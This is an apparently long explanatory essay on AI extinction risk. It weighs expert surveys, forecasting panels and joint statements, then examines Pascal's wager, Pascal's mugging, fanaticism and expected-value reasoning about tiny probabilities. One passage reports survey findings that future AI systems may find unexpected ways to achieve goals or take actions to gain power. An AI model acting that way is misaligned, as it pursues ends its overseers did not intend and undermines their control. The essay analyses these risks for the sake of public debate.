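Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read Grace and colleagues' questions. He declined to answer them because he thought many were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics also declined, the survey would exaggerate how worried researchers are.

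AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts also offered payment, which should have attracted people with no strong opinion. The best reply is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Worry about extinction is unlikely to be why these people took part.

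Judging from a small informal poll, AI Impacts thinks perhaps 10% of non-respondents skipped the survey because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts says is still 5%. A boycott would have to be much larger to explain the result.

AI Impacts is less fair when it compares its 15% response rate with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, which gives the 7.6% they report, and 4,260 ended up in the final data, which gives AI Impacts' 4%. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the closer comparison. That is still only about half of AI Impacts' rate, and O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. They acknowledge that people who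 like answering such questions may not represent the field.

Selection has a much stronger effect when people choose to attend an event. Kestin and Soares asked the Harvard audience described earlier nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. The audience's average answer before the talks began was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Kestin and Soares had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, which may explain some of the difference. But much of it probably comes from who chose to attend talks about extinction.

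### Forecasting panels and smaller disasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer (*How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?*, 2023). *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

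AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12% and of extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* This 3% is a probability, unrelated to the 3% of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry. It is lower than Grace and colleagues' 5%, but it has a deadline and excludes any loss of control that people survive. The experts had also seen 5% estimates beforehand, because the tournament's reading material listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk and four of them were 5%.

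These forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer ones from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause a "major harm event" by 2050. Such an event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Human extinction would involve about 160 million times as many deaths as the 50-death threshold, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk.

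The panel's forecasts that come closest to extinction are about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. An individual expert who held those two estimates and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would have an overall estimate of 4%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 75% would double that to 8%. Evidence about the speed of AI progress can therefore change the estimate a good deal, even if it doesn't show how dangerous rapid progress would be.

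Some of the experts who thought AI would not kill so many people expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Someone could therefore believe that a major harm event is likely and that it would make extinction less likely.

### Whether the figures add evidence

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. She also shows how easily such figures lose their conditions when repeated, because she restates his "within the next decade" as "by 2030". Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same complaint, and a large survey doesn't resolve it. With 1,321 answers, chance variation in who took part would usually move Grace and colleagues' average of 16.2% by only about a percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct errors that the researchers share.

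A survey is evidence of danger only if researchers would have answered differently had the danger been different. There is reason to doubt that they would. AI Impacts cites the 5% from people who had barely thought about the subject to show that worried people didn't distort the sample. But the same result suggests that 5% may be what people say about anything that seems unlikely but serious. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although in the last of those years alone the expected date of human-level AI moved thirteen years closer. (The date and the danger are separate questions, so this isn't conclusive.)

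Researchers' answers should be more informative on questions closer to their work. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. Over 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median below an even chance. These answers bear directly on the second and third steps of the standard case and support the worry about unintended goals better than the worry about power-seeking.

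A reader can still learn something from the overall figure. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 1% but thinks there is a 50% chance that researchers as a group know better, in which case the reader would accept their 5%. The reader should then move to 3%. A second survey with the same result should barely change this, because it mostly confirms what the reader already knew about researchers' views.

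The choice of average matters too. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, which is 16.2%, more than three times the median. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. How much weight those numbers deserve depends on whether the people who gave them know something the others don't or just answer "50%" when they have no idea.

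Surveys are much better evidence of what experts believe. AI Impacts points out that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true. Thousands of survey responses show that it is false.

### What a joint statement adds

In 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that it was meant to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks, which they could find difficult.

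If it succeeded, it also made silence more informative. Suppose a worried researcher has a 10% chance of speaking out alone but a 60% chance of signing a joint statement, and that unworried researchers do neither. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that a particular researcher is worried should lower it to 47% if the researcher has never spoken out, but to 29% if the researcher had the chance to sign and didn't. Supporters of a statement who count signatures as evidence of concern should therefore also count it as some evidence against concern when a researcher could have signed and didn't.

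A list of names is poor evidence of how common a view is, though. An organiser who contacts 20,000 researchers can collect 300 signatures even if only 1.5% of them agree, and could also collect 300 for the opposite view. The signatures aren't independent either, since people are more willing to sign once somebody famous has. Because the 2023 sentence contains no probability, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign it.

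A statement can also be justified because it helps people coordinate, even if it contains no new evidence of danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. John Schulman, who signed it, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did too needs to know that they are also willing.

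The employees' signatures are also some evidence, because the employees are asking for tools that could slow their own industry. But they give up much less by asking for the option to slow down than Coxon did by resigning.

### One standard for "experts are worried" and "experts aren't worried"

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that people should address. It cites the 2023 statement, the 38% of Grace and colleagues' respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and the views of Bengio, Altman and Amodei, among others. These three also signed the statement, so the paper counts them twice. The survey figure also means that most respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance.

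The claim is reasonable if it means that most researchers think the danger deserves attention. Besides the 77% in Field's survey, 70% of Grace and colleagues' respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The claim is false if it means that most researchers expect a catastrophe, because 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones. Just over half also thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

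Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by O'Donovan's team, makes the opposite appeal and answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". But the team asked researchers for their single greatest worry, not whether the existential threat concerned them. Only 7% named jobs and 1.3% the environment, so the same reasoning would imply that researchers aren't concerned about those either. The team also says the value of the answers doesn't lie in their predictive power. If so, the answers can't show that people who predict a catastrophe are wrong.

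Objections to method should be applied just as consistently. Anyone who rejects the 5% because only 15% of researchers replied has more reason to reject the 3%. Someone who rejects it because AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting should also not be reassured that most of them expect good outcomes.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38% said faster. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions and samples. We also can't infer from a researcher's preference for slowing down how likely they think catastrophe is.

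## Pascalian reasoning: tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still want to slow AI down because so many lives are at stake. That can be as sensible as buying fire insurance. But the reasoning can go wrong if the probability is so small that the argument depends only on the size of the stakes. Critics who call AI safety a Pascal's wager or a Pascal's mugging think the case for it has this flaw.

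### Expected value and the wager

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people on average, so it has the higher expected value. Many people would accept that gamble. But a charity with a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people also saves ten on average, and anyone who chooses it over the first charity will almost certainly save nobody and let one person die who could have been saved.

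The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal applied this kind of calculation to belief in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* counts at least three arguments in the paragraph where he does so, and the name usually refers to the last. In that argument, believers gain infinite happiness if God exists, and whatever they give up is finite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a person should believe in God, or at least take steps towards believing, however weak the evidence.

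According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager*, Denis Diderot noticed that Pascal's argument works for other gods too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* adds that the infinite reward needn't come from a god, and that some god might punish the people who wager on him and reward those who don't. Every choice then has some chance of an infinite reward, and therefore infinite expected value, so comparing expected values can't show which choice is best.

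A defender of the wager can answer that we should bet on the most likely god. But that takes evidence about which god is most likely, and Pascal meant his argument to work without it. It would also be a strange coincidence if the rival possibilities cancelled out exactly. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* points out that someone who takes infinite rewards seriously would therefore have to spend their life looking for tiny differences in their probabilities.

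### The mugger's offer

The problem also arises when the stakes are finite. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance of this at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly replies that he believes the larger promise even less, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

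The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The money in the wallet is worth about one happy day to Pascal, so he expects to gain 100 days in exchange for one, and he hands the money over.

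Pascal arguably went wrong by giving every possible promise the same probability. He had already lowered his probability once, when the mugger offered more money. If he had kept lowering it in proportion to the number of days on offer, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him.

Yudkowsky, who named the problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal’s Mugging*, thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause real trouble, because he would readily give the mugger's story a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸. He explains the deeper difficulty in *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013). A common rule for setting priors halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it, so 20 bits reduce the probability to about one in a million. But some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol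 zeros. A promise to save a googolplex lives is barely more complicated than a promise to save a thousand, so it is only slightly less probable under this rule, but its value is vastly greater. The least likely stories then dominate the expected value calculation, and the sum does not converge.

Reasoning is Pascalian when the probability is tiny and the conclusion depends entirely on the size of the stakes. One sign is that evidence hardly affects the conclusion. If a critic shows that the probability is a thousand times smaller than the arguer thought, the arguer multiplies the stakes by a thousand and keeps the conclusion.

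An argument is Pascalian only if it combines high stakes with a tiny probability. A patient who refuses an operation with a 5% chance of killing them is not reasoning like Pascal, because 5% is not a tiny probability. Yudkowsky regrets inventing the phrase "Pascal's mugging" because people now use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever its probability.

No sharp line separates small probabilities from tiny ones. People who defend acting on small chances often mention seatbelts, which are very unlikely to save someone's life on any one journey. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing one is reasonable, but denies that this justifies large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous payoff. This seems right, because wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, and doing so on every journey noticeably reduces a person's overall risk of dying in a crash.

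### Fifty thousand good trades

Ideally, we would have a rule for accepting sensible long shots and refusing the mugger. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every rule has an unpleasant consequence.

In one thought experiment, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then keeps offering similar trades. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it only slightly, to 99.9% of what it was. After ten trades, the person has a 99% chance of ten billion happy years. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

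Taking every trade is reckless, because it gives up a certain good for almost no chance of anything. Refusing a trade at some point is timid, because it means turning down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. A person with those preferences might pay to get the first ticket back, and then start trading again.

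Stopping after ten trades seems sensible, but it is hard to explain why the eleventh would be a mistake. Each known response to the mugger either accepts one of these consequences or avoids the puzzle by disputing the probabilities.

### Putting a ceiling on value

One timid response is that utility is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. If ten billion happy years almost reach that limit, the mugger can add little utility by promising more.

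Beckstead and Thomas test a limit on value with two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of happy years levels off near ten billion, the first bet is better even though the chance of winning is one half, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

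A limit on the total value of the world also makes the value of our actions depend, oddly, on distant events. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be so close to the limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even harder to believe, since another year of suffering doesn't seem any less bad when there have already been many. Kosonen notes that a very high limit still allows some tiny probabilities to dominate a decision.

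### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes end up needlessly poor and close to death. Philosophers call his rule Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested something similar in 1714.

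The rule of ignoring very improbable outcomes gives different answers depending on how finely we divide the outcomes. Ten more years of life could go in countless slightly different ways, each of them extremely improbable. If we ignore each of these, we treat a 50% chance of ten more years as worthless. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) makes the general point that some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which we should ignore.

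Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst results, except to break ties. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, saving a billion lives with a probability just below it still counts for less than saving one life with a probability just above it. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* also lists arbitrariness among the objections.

Ignoring tiny probabilities also creates a problem for groups. Suppose 100,000 donors could each reduce the risk of a disaster by one in ten million, and all of them ignore probabilities below one in a million. Each donor concludes that giving is pointless, although together they could have reduced the risk by one percentage point.

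### Doubting large promises more

We can lower the probability of a promise as its size grows, instead of changing how we value outcomes. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that because very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, the prior probability that you are in that position should shrink in proportion to that number. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. If the mugger promises to save a thousand times as many people, his promise becomes a thousand times less likely, and its expected value stays the same.

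The penalty can make a person impossible to persuade. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky and shows his victim the machine that will save a googolplex people. The victim still refuses to pay, because a human brain cannot take in enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The victim rejects them too, because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, which would give everyone alive today far too much influence.

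The problem is less serious when the numbers are less extreme. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at around 1 in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person's eyes deliver in a fraction of a second. He favours combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, though he isn't entirely happy with this solution.

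*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* also defends priors that penalise huge stakes, and admits that these priors would still make some long shots worth taking. The priors don't solve the devil's puzzle either, because the devil's probabilities are given in the story and the dying person has no reason to doubt them.

The leverage penalty lowers the probability that one person's choice will decide the fate of billions, but not the probability that billions will die. So it gives no reason to think an AI catastrophe is less likely just because it would be so bad. A record showing that larger disasters are rarer would give such a reason, but that would be ordinary evidence about disasters rather than a leverage penalty.

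### Accepting the gamble

The last response is to accept that a tiny chance of a large enough prize can be worth any certain good. Philosophers call this view fanaticism, and Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for it. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 that would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic says the research is the better choice.

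Wilkinson acknowledges that this sounds absurd, but replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. This is a fair reason to distrust the feeling of absurdity, but the case for fanaticism also relies on intuitions about small probabilities, such as the feeling that a prize ten times as large is worth a 0.1% drop in probability.

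He mainly argues that the alternatives are worse. For instance, someone who rejects fanaticism may need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt before choosing between two charities today, for the same reason that remote galaxies mattered under a limit on value.

Fanaticism has its own problems. If a large enough finite prize can justify any gamble, an infinite prize can too, so a fanatic faces Pascal's wager again. Kosonen describes another problem, using a game that awards two lives if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, so a fanatic values the game above any result it could produce. Suppose the fanatic owns a slightly better version of the game. Once they learn its result, they will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh play of the ordinary game. If they foresee this, they will pay $50 in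 advance to prevent the exchange, even though they could have kept the better game for free.

Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive, but most practical decisions don't depend on resolving it, since the responses differ mainly when probabilities are extremely small. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it hard to name a view that undermines the case for the usual projects to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo also thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

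### Shrinking a rough estimate

Pascal knew what the mugger was offering, but with a real project, both the probability of success and the size of the benefit may be guesses. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that people shouldn't act on expected value estimates based on such guesses without adjusting them first.

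A restaurant with three reviews that average five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews that average 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handled a similar problem by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A new beer with one five-star review therefore scored only about 3.8, while one with a hundred scored 4.9.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to good deeds. Suppose a person's prior for the value of an action is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where the standard deviation measures how widely actions typically vary. An estimate of the action's value also has a bell-shaped error. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the adjustment, which averages the prior and the estimate and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. With this prior, it simplifies to:

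adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

An estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 if its error is 1, to 1 if its error is 3, and to about 0.1 (10 ÷ 101) if its error is 10. If the error is always as large as the estimate, as Karnofsky assumes for a mugger's promise, larger promises are worth less, and a promise of 1,000 is worth about 0.001.

A rough estimate clearly deserves less trust than a precise one. How much less depends on the prior. A bell curve is a severe choice because it gives a value of 10 or more a probability of about 1 in 10²³, which practically rules out any action that good.

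Suppose instead that 99 out of 100 programmes achieve nothing and the other achieves 10. This prior has almost the same mean and standard deviation as the previous one. But an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 raises the chance that a programme is the successful one from 1% to 72%, which makes its expected value 7.2, compared with 1 under the previous prior. If the error is 10, the expected value is only about 0.16. The very rough estimate therefore has little effect under either prior, whereas the moderately rough one can raise the expected value substantially if outstanding programmes exist.

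In 2011, Karnofsky responded to people who said that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. This argument is plainly Pascalian, since it makes evidence of success irrelevant. His adjustment counts against a charity that relies on the stakes and has no good argument that it can reduce the risk, but he doesn't think it rules out work on extinction in general.

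### How large the risk is, and how much an action reduces it

Thornley pointed out that AI safety work could still be a Pascal's mugging even if catastrophe is likely, because one person's effort may be very unlikely to prevent it. A summary of Kosonen's working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* likewise distinguishes between a risk that is too small to matter and a risk on which one person's effect is too small to matter.

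The following illustration assumes a 5% risk of extinction and counts only the eight billion people alive today:

| Action | Reduction in the risk | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Governments halve the risk | 1 in 40 | 200 million |
| A programme removes a hundredth of it | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million |
| A donor makes a small difference | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| A donor makes a minute difference | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

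None of this is Pascalian for governments, because a 1 in 40 chance of preventing a disaster is far from tiny, and the case would hold even if the estimates were much lower. Yudkowsky answers the charge of Pascal's mugging similarly: he expects people alive now to have many moderately likely chances of affecting the future, so nobody needs to rely on very unlikely ones.

The reply depends on the risk being reasonably large, which published estimates mostly support. Someone like Claire, the sceptical forecaster who put the risk at one in a billion, can't use it. By her estimate, eliminating the risk would avert only eight expected deaths among people alive today. If she still wanted to spend billions on eliminating it for the sake of future generations, her reasoning would be Pascalian.

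A single donor also has to consider what else the money could do. Wilkinson's donor can save one life for certain by giving $2,000 to the malaria charity. If the same money reduces the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, it saves an average of 0.008 lives among people alive today, so the malaria charity saves 125 times as many. The AI donation can match the malaria charity only if at least a trillion lives would be lost to extinction, which means counting people who don't exist yet.

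But suppose the $2,000 goes to the programme in the table, which costs $1 billion, and that each dollar contributes equally. The donation then reduces the risk by one in a billion and saves eight lives in expectation. Whether the argument for donating needs to count future generations therefore depends on how much the donation reduces the risk, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

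A chance of one in a billion still sounds Pascalian. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that the case for working on such problems is much like the case for voting. One vote almost never decides an election, yet people don't think voters are being mugged. The comparison is persuasive because the voters together certainly decide the result, so a single voter's small chance is a share of something substantial. The donors' chances are like this only if the programme as a whole works. We can use many past elections to estimate the chance that one vote decides the result, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the effect of a research programme.

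The leverage penalty offers a rough check. If everyone alive had an equal share in removing the 5% risk, each share would be worth 0.05 expected lives. A donor who expects to save eight lives is therefore claiming 160 times the average influence. That isn't outlandish, because most people do nothing about AI risk, but the donor should have some evidence for it.

An action could also make things worse, much as a god might punish the people who bet on him. Safety research, for example, might speed up AI development or give a company false confidence. If there is a 51% chance that the donation reduces the risk by one in a billion and a 49% chance that it increases it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls from eight lives to 0.16. Evidence about whether the programme helps or harms is then more useful than a larger estimate of the stakes.

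*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how bad the reasoning can get without such evidence. Its mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a free pint. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magic. If an argument for an AI charity would work equally well for buying a stranger a drink, it depends entirely on the size of the stakes.

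### Counting the people who might live

The estimated stakes become astronomical when they include everyone who might ever live. Bostrom has calculated that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. On average, reducing the risk of losing them all by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives, and a donor who reduced it by only one in a trillion would save 10,000.

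The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates are far too high. One reason is that surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next. Suppose that every century has the same risk r of extinction, and that a century of human life is worth v. Surviving this century then secures an expected future worth v ÷ r, including the current century. If a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk, it lowers the chance of extinction by f × r. Multiplying the two gives:

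value of the programme = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The level of risk does not affect the programme's value, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less of a future to save. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of human life.

If every century has eight billion lives and a 5% risk, surviving this century secures 160 billion lives on average. The programme that removes a hundredth of the risk therefore saves an average of 80 million lives, which is twenty times the figure when only people alive today are counted, but far from astronomical. The donor with a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the difference saves an average of 0.16 lives, and should still give to the malaria charity.

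Thorstad also objects that people confuse the risk in one century with the risk over all of history. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Someone who improves the odds for this century alone has therefore done much less than Bostrom's calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that people will choose to have enough children to fill the available space, which current birth rates give some reason to doubt.

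The best reply is that this century may be unusually dangerous. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century afterwards, perhaps because people had learned to control AI, surviving this century would secure about eight trillion lives in expectation. The donor with a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the difference would then save eight. But the risk would have to fall a long way and stay low, and someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous has to explain why people would be so much safer after living alongside it for a while. A good explanation may exist, and it would affect the donor's decision far more than a higher estimate of how many people could live in other galaxies.

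Thorstad's objections apply to arguments that need astronomical stakes. The argument for governments in the table doesn't need such stakes, because it relies on the number of people alive today, which none of the objections reduces.

### When the enormous prize is a reason to hurry

Supporters of faster AI development can make the same kind of argument in reverse. Advanced AI might cure most diseases and end poverty, and they may conclude that such a vast potential gain justifies a small chance of catastrophe.

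Some arguments that multiply probabilities by large stakes are reasonable. About 60 million people die each year. If there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would soon prevent most of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lose up to six million expected lives. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, which would save an expected eight million of the people alive today, but not if it lowered the risk only to 4.95%, which would save four million. These probabilities are moderate, and evidence about medicine or safety research could change the answer either way.

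The argument becomes Pascalian if the probability of the benefits no longer matters. Someone might say that even a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ blissful lives is worth 100 billion lives, and therefore justifies any risk to the eight billion people alive now. Anyone who rejects the mugger's offer, or the claim that any chance of preventing extinction is enough, should reject this argument too.

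It also fails on its own terms, because human extinction would probably destroy the prize as well. If the future at stake lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of it. Delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of reaching that future by slightly more than one in 100 million. Astronomical stakes therefore favour delay, unless it becomes permanent or exposes people to other dangers, such as nuclear war.

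Supporters of a pause can't just adopt this calculation, though, because nobody can tell whether a particular pause would raise humanity's chances by one in 100 million or lower them by as much. They need an argument like the one for the one-year delay, where the reduction in risk is large enough to debate with evidence.
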